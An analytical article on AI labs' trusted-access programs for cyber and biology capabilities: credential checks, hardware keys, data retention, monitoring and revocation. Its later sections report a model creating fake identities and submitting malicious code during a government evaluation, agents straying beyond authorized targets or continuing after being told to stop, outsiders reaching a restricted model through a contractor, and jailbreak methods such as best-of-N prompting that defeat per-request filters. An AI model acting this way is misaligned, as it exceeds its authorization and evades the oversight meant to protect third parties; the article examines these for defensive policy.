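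Anthropic's arrangement makes tiers easier to adjust. A change to the classifiers can take effect without training another model, and approved users work with a model that rarely argues with them. But it puts more weight on the classifiers. If an attacker gets past them, or gets Red Team Access with a false application, the model behind them is less likely to refuse. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity against Opus 5.5. OpenAI's arrangement offers a second barrier for the general-purpose model, but GPT‑5.6‑Cyber largely gives that barrier up. (The companies used different tasks and scoring, so 34 of 50 and 95.0% don't show which higher tier is more permissive.)

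In both programs, the easiest tier to enter unlocked very little of the offensive work in these tests, which suits its lighter entry checks. But the tests leave out the work that the lower tiers are meant to unlock, and some of that work, such as finding vulnerabilities, could also help attackers.

According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says it is confident, based on the results, that it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results show that the settings separate the tiers on these 10 challenges. But whether wider sharing is safe also depends on who gets into each tier and what they do there, which CyScenarioBench doesn't measure.

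The tests also don't show how often approved users are still blocked from work their tier permits. Anthropic warns that this may happen in all of its tiers while it refines its safeguards. To measure it, a provider would need to run a set of permitted tasks for each tier, such as malware analysis for Defense Access and authorized penetration tests for Red Team Access, and count how many the safeguards stopped. Neither company has published such a count alongside these results.

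## Credentials for biology

A pathogen that spreads between people could kill far more people than a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid, and it can't be patched the way software can. Biology programs therefore have to plan for a more severe worst case than cyber programs do, and block some kinds of help even for users with strong credentials.

Legitimate users are easier to recognize in biology than in cybersecurity. A skilled security researcher may work alone at home, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept individuals into the lower tiers of their cyber programs. A biologist who designs a new protein, however, must make and test it before it is useful. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) points out that this usually requires a job at a research institution or a formal collaboration with one. These institutions already vet the people they hire and review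 their experiments, often through a biosafety committee.

In the United States, laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins must also register with the Federal Select Agent Program. They name a responsible official and restrict access to the materials, and the Justice Department assesses the risk posed by each person who seeks it. A provider could check much of this without creating a new test.

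A committee that approves an experiment with a virus doesn't read the scientist's conversations with an AI model. Institutional oversight is good evidence that somebody supervises the laboratory, but weaker evidence about what its staff will ask an AI model.

### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI has four programs for biology, and all of them take applications from organizations, labs or research teams.

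| Program | Who may apply | What OpenAI considers | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations doing biology research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, fit with the institution's mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
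| GPT‑Rosalind | Organizations worldwide, labs at US universities | Public benefit, governance, security | Specialized biology models |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams worldwide that build defensive tools | How the project would make society more resilient | Sponsored use of GPT‑Rosalind, help with launching a product |

Special access has the least specific entry requirements. An institution applies through its account representative, and OpenAI weighs a range of safety indicators. Answers associated with weaponization or other acute risks stay blocked even after approval.

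The terms for mainline models are more detailed. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants state a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A reviewer can then check a claim to study coronaviruses, for example, against a university virology department's public record of such work. The permitted work is broad and includes vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. The form doesn't specify which requests the models will stop refusing after approval.

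Applicants also confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. They report this themselves on a form, but OpenAI can ask for documents before or at any time after approval.

The contract gives an organization reasons to keep its promises. False information counts as a serious breach, and the customer must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If a violation leads to claims against OpenAI, the customer covers them, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. A front company with no assets risks very little by signing these terms, unlike a university or drug company, which has money and a reputation to lose. The reporting rule may also discourage some honest organizations from looking closely for misuse, since OpenAI can suspend a customer that reports it.

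GPT‑Rosalind has stricter requirements. During its research preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, accountable leadership and strong security, and the person submitting it had to pass a government ID check. OpenAI first offered the model only to Enterprise customers in the United States but later accepted organizations worldwide. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced a managed workspace for those without an Enterprise account.

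OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two current access tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and requires a further review. Both tiers offer version 5.5 of the model, but Discovery users get different safeguards and stricter monitoring. Only the Research tier includes the newest version.

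University labs in the United States can apply through a separate academic plan, with the scientist who runs the lab leading the application. The plan doesn't include the API. Neither plan lets a company build GPT‑Rosalind into a product for its own customers, whom OpenAI hasn't checked.

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program pays for participants' access. OpenAI asks applicants how their work would improve society's resilience and what support they need. Suitable projects include detecting outbreaks early, modeling how they spread and developing countermeasures. A related route is open to US government and allied teams with approved public-health or biodefense missions. According to OpenAI, early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

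Defensive work can come close to the most dangerous research. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, plans to use GPT‑Rosalind partly to characterize emerging biological threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) therefore rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. The ban uses a US executive order's definition of this research and covers planning and troubleshooting as well as experiments.

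### How much GPT‑Rosalind opens

The newest version, GPT‑Rosalind‑6, allows a fairly clean comparison between a model with and without special access. It has the same weights (the numbers learned in training) as GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship general model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI trained separate models for its higher tier.

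On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT‑Rosalind‑6, which requires special access, refused 9.4%. The special-access model therefore answers about 20 more questions in every 100. Astra already answers about 71 in every 100, but these figures don't show how many of those answers OpenAI's outer filters would block for an ordinary user.

GPT‑Rosalind‑6 got 78.3% of the answers right, compared with 63.3% for Astra. Since the two have the same weights, most of the gap probably comes from questions that Astra declined. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate what the model could do if its safety training were hiding some of its ability. This raises GPT‑Rosalind‑6 to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. OpenAI gave version 5.5 the same rating.

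Version 5.5 refused only 1.8% of the questions. An approved lab that switches to the newer model may therefore get more refusals, though it can keep the older model for existing work. More caution could make sense for a more capable model, because its harmful answers would be more useful. But the test doesn't show whether the extra refusals stopped anything dangerous, or how often real customers run into them.

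### What Anthropic and Google offer

Anthropic often reroutes a biology question instead of refusing it. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, a classifier on Claude Fable 5.1 can pass the question to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological ability. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for vetted researchers, but biology labs can join only by invitation, whereas penetration-testing firms can read Anthropic's cyber requirements and apply.

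In August 2026, Anthropic updated the classifier and cut rerouted biology requests by roughly 85%, without requiring users to show credentials. A more precise classifier can therefore solve part of the problem that access programs address if it still catches dangerous requests, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether this one does.

Anthropic also checks scientists' positions for reasons unrelated to safeguards. It requires applicants for its team plan for scientists to lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution. A separate program gives researchers free API credits. As of January 2026, those credits covered only Anthropic's standard models, and recipients were not exempt from its usage policy. A verified scientist may therefore pay less to use Claude but still have the same requests refused.

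Google DeepMind uses affiliation to decide how people can use AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that anyone can use a version online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. A downloaded model is much harder to supervise than one that runs on Google's computers. The rule also excludes drug companies, which aren't obviously more dangerous than universities. Carter and Butchello note that companies often have both commercial and security reasons for such limits, so the rule isn't purely a check for misuse.

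### Checking the scientist

AlphaFold 3 is one of a group of specialized biology tools that predict how molecules behave or design new ones. Many of these tools produce sequences of letters that represent proteins or DNA. Feldman and colleagues argue that filters are poorly suited to judging this output. A keyword filter searches for suspicious terms, which a user can avoid. A homology search compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens, so it may miss a design with a similar effect but a different sequence. The ideal filter would predict what the sequence does, but current software can't reliably predict whether a new protein would be toxic or make a pathogen more dangerous.

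Feldman and colleagues propose a system modeled on the know-your-customer checks and transaction monitoring that banks use against money laundering. In the first tier, scientists apply through their research institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose and takes responsibility for vetting them. The organization that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust. It might consider whether they have a biosafety committee, receive federally funded grants or have followed the rules in the past. Requirements could be light for a small protein model, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to institutions with proven oversight.

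The host would also reject anyone on certain government lists, such as those for sanctions and terrorist organizations, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. These lists are objective and easy to check, but they include only people a government has already identified.

In the second tier, software screens the tool's output for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions. If it finds a match, a person compares the output with the scientist's declared purpose. Someone developing a flu vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, would have to explain them.

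The third tier checks for patterns over time, such as repeated matches or use at unusual hours. Software can raise an alert, but a person decides whether to suspend the account.

The second tier uses the same imperfect filters that Feldman and colleagues criticize, but a reviewer makes the decision. Suppose 10,000 honest scientists use a tool, and 1,000 of them study viruses. In a year, the filters flag 80% of the virus researchers and 1% of the others, or 890 people. Because the virus researchers declared their purpose, the reviewer can quickly clear the 800 who were flagged and spend more time on the other 90.

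A malicious user who claimed to study mitochondria would be in the smaller group, but one who claimed to develop vaccines would be among the 800 and would probably pass. The declared purpose is useful only if the institution checked it properly in the first tier. If the software misses a new design, there is no match to review.

Scientists without an employer could ask an institution to sponsor them. The institution would vet the person and the project, and any misuse would damage its standing. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor would also signal risk, though probably only weakly. An institution gains little from sponsoring a stranger and may lose its access if something goes wrong, so many would refuse honest applicants too.

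The main penalty for misuse is losing access. Hosts could share lists of the people and institutions they have removed, so that someone banned from one tool couldn't move to another. An institution that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people could lose access for all its staff, which would give it a strong reason to vet carefully. But a mistaken entry on a shared list could shut an honest scientist out of every major tool, and the proposal leaves appeals to each host.

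Feldman and colleagues believe the burden on scientists would be small because most would need only one approval and already deal with similar paperwork. They base this on existing practice and the banking analogy rather than a trial. The analogy is also imperfect, because banks can use many confirmed cases of financial crime to improve their monitoring, while a biology host would probably have very few confirmed cases.

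The system can't control a model that people run on their own computers, so Feldman and colleagues say that the tools it covers must not be open source. They also concede that a well-funded government could set up a front institution, and that insiders with real jobs would be hard to detect.

### Matching the check to the tool

Some biology tools need less control than this. The framework by Carter and Butchello, published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sorts tools into four risk levels and sets requirements for each. The requirements are lighter when people use a tool through an API than when they download the whole model.

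| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who can download it | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | Learns from many kinds of proteins or genomes, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: Medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
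| 4: High | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Credential requirements are lower for API access because the host can watch for unusual requests, keep the safeguards in place and withdraw access. Someone who downloads the full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and once a model is openly available, its developer can't withdraw it.

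For the basic check, a host confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. Users who need to show a reason for access also go through a stronger identity check, such as a video call or a government ID. The host then looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. To check the plans for a specific project, the host can ask for grant documents, confirm that the institution supports the work, or contact a colleague who knows about it. A fake project plan might pass, but the attacker would need an accomplice to vouch for it if the host contacted a colleague.

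Developers often have to choose the risk level themselves. Carter and Butchello advise a higher level for tools that use new experimental data, produce designs unlike anything in nature, or work across many organisms. But they acknowledge that the field has no established method for assigning levels, and many developers can't afford a full expert assessment. A developer who wants a tool to spread widely also has a reason to rate it low-risk.

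The framework gives equitable access the same importance as security. Common signs of legitimacy put people at newer or poorer institutions at a disadvantage, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore want clear, consistent criteria that are flexible enough for unusual circumstances. For example, an applicant without publications could offer a reasonable explanation instead. One expert they interviewed wanted a person to review the evidence, and another participant stressed free or low-cost access.

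This flexibility makes the checks fairer but also easier to fool, since an attacker can offer a reasonable explanation too. An API could reduce this conflict by letting the host monitor how a laboratory uses the tool. The host might then accept weaker evidence from a small laboratory for API access, but ask for stronger evidence before letting anyone download the tool. APIs also help researchers who lack the computers or technical skills to run a model themselves.

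Someone still has to pay for the reviewers and computing power. A university lab with high staff turnover may struggle to keep even a simple registration system running. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that could host many tools and check users consistently. But a platform run by the US government might put off scientists abroad, and one interviewee warned that some researchers may fear funding cuts or intimidation if their interests become known.

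### Pathogen data and DNA orders

Another option is to control the data before anyone trains a model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI models with sensitive biological data. Carter and Butchello explain that this could work because data is a major bottleneck for biology tools, especially those that deal with pathogens. If a laboratory measures which changes make a virus more contagious and restricts the results, other developers can't easily train a model on them. Some controls like this already exist. GISAID, a database of flu virus and other pathogen sequences, requires registration with an institutional email address, and one foundation in the NTI case studies removes known pathogen and toxin sequences from the data it shares. But restrictions do little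 about data that is already public, and they can also keep results from people developing vaccines.

Checks can also come after someone has used a model. A biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which have experience checking both orders and customers. For a harmless sequence, Carter and Butchello describe checking the customer's institutional affiliation as best practice. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, companies look more closely at the customer's identity and plans. They often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than NTI recommends for even the riskiest AI tools. The stricter checks are reasonable because the customer receives physical material.

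According to Feldman and colleagues, US guidance from 2024 covered both screening DNA orders against databases of dangerous sequences and verifying customers' identities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening, customer verification and data sharing among DNA companies, with enforcement tied to federal research funding. Feldman and colleagues want checks on AI tools as well, because a person could share a dangerous design or have it made abroad.

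However, the two sets of checks may rely on the same documents. Suppose a fake research institute has a 10% chance of getting access to a design tool and a 10% chance of getting a dangerous DNA order filled. If the checks are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. But if any false documents that satisfy the AI provider also satisfy the DNA company, the chance is still 10%. The institute can also try other DNA companies, which improves its chances as reapplying to an AI provider does. Sharing information about rejected customers would make this harder.

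How thoroughly a company checks a customer also depends on whether its screening flags the sequence. If someone uses an AI tool to disguise a dangerous sequence as a harmless one, the company may ask only for an affiliation. Microsoft worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, to manage access to data and tools from a study of this weakness, because the material could help people evade screening. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first companies in the Rosalind Biodefense program, is developing software that screens DNA orders by function, including new designs. To succeed, the company will have to make progress on the same prediction problem that led Feldman and colleagues to focus on the scientist.

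## Keeping access with the person who was approved

A provider checks an applicant once, and after that it deals only with an account. Someone may steal the account, borrow it from a colleague or copy one of its access keys. The approved employee may change jobs, or the approved firm may sell the model's help to strangers. An AI agent working for an honest user may do something the user never asked for. In all these cases, the provider's records still show an approved customer.

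In the earlier example, the credential stopped being good enough once about 12 of the 100 malicious users could get it. The harm is the same whether those 12 forged their documents or took over accounts from people who had passed the check honestly. A strict entry check is therefore worth little if approved accounts are easy to steal.

### Signing in

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register at least one FIDO2 hardware key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. FIDO2 is a standard for signing in without sending a secret. During registration, the device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives OpenAI the public one. At each sign-in, OpenAI sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. A criminal can't reuse an old signature because the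 next sign-in has a different number. The signature also covers the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake OpenAI site won't work on the real one.

This protection fails if a thief can copy the private key. These sign-in keys are called passkeys, and many sync between devices through a password manager. Anyone who breaks into the password manager gets the passkeys too. OpenAI therefore doesn't count passkeys saved on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. It requires the private key to stay inside a physical device that can't export it.

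OpenAI can't inspect the device, so it relies on attestation. The manufacturer builds a separate signing key into the device, along with a certificate. During registration, the device uses that key to sign a statement that identifies its model and includes the new public key. OpenAI checks the signature to confirm that the passkey belongs to a genuine device of that model. If the model's certified design keeps private keys inside the device, the passkey's private key should be impossible to copy. A program imitating a hardware key doesn't have the manufacturer's signing key, so it can't sign such a statement.

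Attestation identifies the device but not the person holding it. An approved user can still lend the key to a friend, and malware on the user's computer can take over a session after the user signs in. But a hardware key can be in only one place, so it can't be sold to fifty buyers at once the way a password can. The second sign-in method that OpenAI requires is another weak point, because it can be an ordinary passkey. A careful user would register a second hardware key instead.

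OpenAI's August announcement set a September 1, 2026 deadline for hardware keys, but its latest help page gives existing individual users until October 1. Organizations go through a separate process, but members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who have individual access still need a key.

Attackers who can't sign in often try to recover the account by claiming to have lost the sign-in key. A Daybreak user who has lost every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key and then has to wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice the attempt. Support staff can't shorten the process or reset the password, so an honest user who also loses the recovery key may lose the account permanently.

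Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Red Team and Specialized Access require a type that resists phishing, and Defense Access requires it from December 15, 2026.

### Keys that software uses

Software can't tap a hardware key, so it usually connects with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Developers sometimes leave these keys in published code by accident, and attackers steal them from servers.

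One remedy is to make keys expire. Until December 15, Anthropic's Defense Access requires API keys to expire within seven days. If a seven-day key leaks at a random point in its life, the thief has three and a half days on average to use it, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year. The attacker mentioned earlier, who used a stolen key for about three weeks, would have had to steal at least two more, though seven days is still long enough to write an exploit.

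Anthropic therefore requires workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access to disable API keys, and the requirement extends to Defense Access on December 15. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which the cloud service that runs a customer's software confirms the software's identity, and the software receives a short-lived access token. This leaves no permanent key to leak, although an intruder who controls the software can still request tokens.

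OpenAI ties Daybreak access to keys from an approved project. For GPT‑6 Cyber, it also keeps a list of the internet addresses from which each customer may connect, so a thief who copies a key would also have to break into the customer's network to use it.

### Seats and departing staff

Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per customer and Specialized Access to 25. A customer can add only people from the team named in its application, and every administrator of its Console organization counts toward the limit. If the organization exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until the customer removes enough people. A bank with 50,000 employees therefore can't extend one team's approval to the whole company.

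Limiting the number of users also gives attackers fewer accounts to target, though this may reduce the risk by less than it seems. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one user does so within a year is about 22% with 25 users, 53% with 75, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

When an employee leaves, the employer has to remove their access, because the provider usually doesn't know they have left. Red Team and Specialized Access require users to have accounts at the company's domain and devices the company controls. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which lets the employer end a person's access to many services at once. OpenAI's customers can assign Daybreak to a role in their workspace, and changes take about 10 minutes to apply.

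Individual users are harder to keep track of. A penetration tester who got access as an individual and then left the profession still has the same passport and hardware key. Neither company's program guide sets an expiry date for approvals. An employee who stays in the job but whose intentions worsen passes all these checks, because they are still the person the provider approved.

### Selling access through a product

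A security firm could build a chatbot on its approved account and sell subscriptions. Its subscribers would then get the relaxed safeguards without Anthropic verifying their credentials. Anthropic's approval therefore covers only the account holder's own security work by default, including independent research for bug bounties. Anthropic can remove account holders from the program if they serve clients without further approval.

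A firm needs this approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and send clients only finished work they have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use a tool for a defensive task but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both and aims to decide in about a week. It doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves, because that would extend the firm's credential to people Anthropic hasn't checked.

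The arrangement makes the firm's staff responsible for noticing a suspicious client. Someone who hires the firm to test a system they don't own could still receive a useful report on how to break into it.

Selling models through other companies' platforms raises a similar problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that OpenAI can see the user, the environment and the purpose of a request less directly when the request comes through one of these platforms. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, especially there.

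### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

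One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Bloomberg's source, quoted in a forum post by Tymoteusz, said that this person already had permission to use Anthropic models and software for evaluation work. The group then guessed the new model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Details of the naming format had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. According to Fortune (2026), the group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its report on April 21.

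Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, but that statement does not confirm every detail of the story.

If the account is right, a contractor's permission for one kind of work also gave access to a model it was not supposed to cover, and the only remaining obstacle was an address that outsiders could guess. The contractor then shared the access, so nobody had to fool the reviewers who chose the approved organizations. Checking each account against a list of people approved for Mythos Preview would probably have stopped the group, even after it guessed the address. Restrictions on customers don't help if people who work for the provider's suppliers can get in another way.

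The group reportedly used the model for simple tasks such as building websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes this to a wish to avoid attention. A system that screens for harmful requests would not have flagged a request for a website, so it can't replace a check on who is using the model.

### Why approval comes with monitoring

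Monitoring can catch some of what account security misses. Someone with a stolen key may work at different hours from the real user, or suddenly ask for attacks on systems the user has never mentioned. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behavior.

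The provider needs stored data to make these comparisons. Under zero data retention, it can run a classifier on each request, but then it discards the text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works. A filter that checks each request separately can't connect these attempts, or the parts of a project split into harmless pieces.

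Banks, hospitals and law firms often want zero data retention because their conversations contain information they have promised or are legally required to protect. Many of them are also the defenders these programs are meant to help.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. By default, its staff can't read them. A small group of reviewers can open a conversation for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. An attacker who asks one question every five weeks might therefore never have two questions on record at once.

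Anthropic also requires data retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, except for internal use by organizations it has exempted. The program normally requires human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support this review, so only exempted organizations can use the program there.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default, and customers can apply for zero data retention. Approval for Daybreak doesn't change a customer's retention settings, but a customer that wants zero data retention with GPT‑6 Cyber has to set up Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI previewed in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic later announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier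 Safeguards.

### Who gets the warning

Both systems are supposed to let software look for patterns over time without giving the provider's staff access to the customer's conversations.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls |
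| What the software examines | A rolling window of traffic | Patterns across related interactions |
| Who gets an alert | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees only its category and severity |
| Who investigates | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who can choose to share the content with OpenAI |

The customer can choose which parts of Anthropic's system to turn on, including its own storage and fully automated review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in fall 2026 and has let some customers use zero data retention on its Fable models in the meantime.

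Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a key from a bank, the bank's security team can check whether the employee really made the requests, probably faster than Anthropic could. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the bank then needs staff to handle the alerts.

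Alerting the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. A front company that received the alert would learn that the software had detected something and could change its methods. Anthropic limits this risk by offering the system only to eligible customers. Real-time classifiers still apply to customers using the temporary zero-retention arrangement, which Anthropic can withdraw in response to misuse.

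OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company learns what kind of activity the software found and can decide whether to act on it. OpenAI could suspend a front company that stayed silent. But if the alert were a mistake, OpenAI could see the conversation that would clear an honest customer only if the customer shared it.

As a stronger measure, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It can then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair but also gives a dishonest customer a useful warning.

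### Taking access away

An individual Daybreak user can automatically lose approval by turning off the extra account security or removing the last qualifying hardware key. Turning the protection back on doesn't restore access. The user has to verify their identity again and go through another review, which makes sense because someone else might have taken over the account while it was less secure.

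Other revocations depend on the provider's judgment. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Narrowing lets it respond to weak evidence without cutting off a defender. Revocation prevents only future use, so the customer still has any exploit the model has already written.

To revoke access selectively, a provider must also know which users a decision affects. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic believed the order followed the discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). The company disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified the order.

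Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't immediately separate the affected users from the rest, so it shut both models down for everyone. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join Project Glasswing, learned that it would no longer get access. Anthropic has since made Fable 5 available again.

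More identity checks might not have solved the problem. Unlike a passport, a company's registration number doesn't show the nationality of the employees who use its account. A credential collected for one purpose may lack the information needed for a later decision.

### When an agent does the work

A credential is evidence that a person can be trusted, but not that an AI agent working for them can be. A penetration tester with an excellent record may have a client's permission to test one server. If she gives the job to an agent, it might follow a connection to another company's server and attack that too. This could happen even if the hardware key, seat limit and identity check all worked and she acted honestly.

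OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its description of Daybreak, which warns that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model pursues something its user didn't intend. Relaxing a classifier for a trusted user also relaxes it for the agent working for that user. A filter that blocks attacks on live systems stops them whether a criminal requested them or an agent chose them. Removing the filter for a verified user gives up both protections, even though the verification is evidence only about the user.

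An agent can stray far from what a trustworthy user wants, as Mythos 5 did when the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated it in July 2026. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Anthropic described the behavior as severe. The institute, a government body that tests AI for safety, would pass almost any check of identity or purpose, but this didn't restrain the model. One evaluation can't show how often agents do this for ordinary customers, who give them different tasks.

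The controls for this problem restrict what the agent can do. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the open internet or sensitive live systems, and to test the sandbox's boundaries regularly. Customers can also specify which systems and actions they have authorized, and enforce those limits with permission settings. As long as the sandbox holds, an agent confined to a copy of the client's server can't attack another company.

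Some authorized tests have to run on live systems because a sandbox would defeat their purpose. For Codex, OpenAI strongly encourages customers to use auto-review instead of giving the agent full access. Auto-review examines actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out, and can block those with a significant risk of destruction. OpenAI has changed the default settings accordingly, but its August announcement didn't make the change compulsory. Monitoring may also show that an agent continued after its user told it to stop, which is one of the risks OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing to detect. By then the agent may already have acted, and if the provider suspends the account, an honest tester loses access because of something she didn't choose to do.

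## Whether credentials predict what users do

Trusted-access programs rely on a prediction that people who pass the checks will misuse the model less often than people who don't. The providers' tests of their access tiers don't measure whether that prediction is correct.

A proper test of whether credentials predict misuse would compare misuse rates among approved users, applicants the provider refused, and people who never applied. The groups would have to be making similar requests. Approved penetration testers ask for exploits every day and most customers never do, so comparing all approved users with all other customers could make the approved group look worse only because its work is riskier.

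The provider would also need to apply one definition of misuse to all users. OpenAI forbids approved cyber users from reselling access or working on systems without permission. Lending an account to a subcontractor and breaking into a hospital's systems would both break the rules, but counting them together would be a poor measure of harm.

### What the companies have published

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding its cyber program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. By November, OpenAI was saying "thousands" of security professionals took part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people applied, how many it refused, or how many approved users it later removed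 or caught misusing their access.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts across all its services in the first half of 2026, about ten times the 1.1 million that Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported for the second half of 2024. Neither page separates verified users from the rest.

Anthropic may have had more users, better detection or a broader count, so the increase doesn't show that misuse grew tenfold. The earlier page mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the later one adds breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries. The number of banned accounts also isn't the number of people banned. One operator can open hundreds of accounts, and Anthropic found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen customers. Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026,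 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes individual cases in detail, but Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common misuse is. Anthropic also reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. It had restricted Mythos to vetted organizations, but ordinary customers could use Fable, behind strong safeguards. The vetting, the safeguards or gaps in detection could each explain the result.

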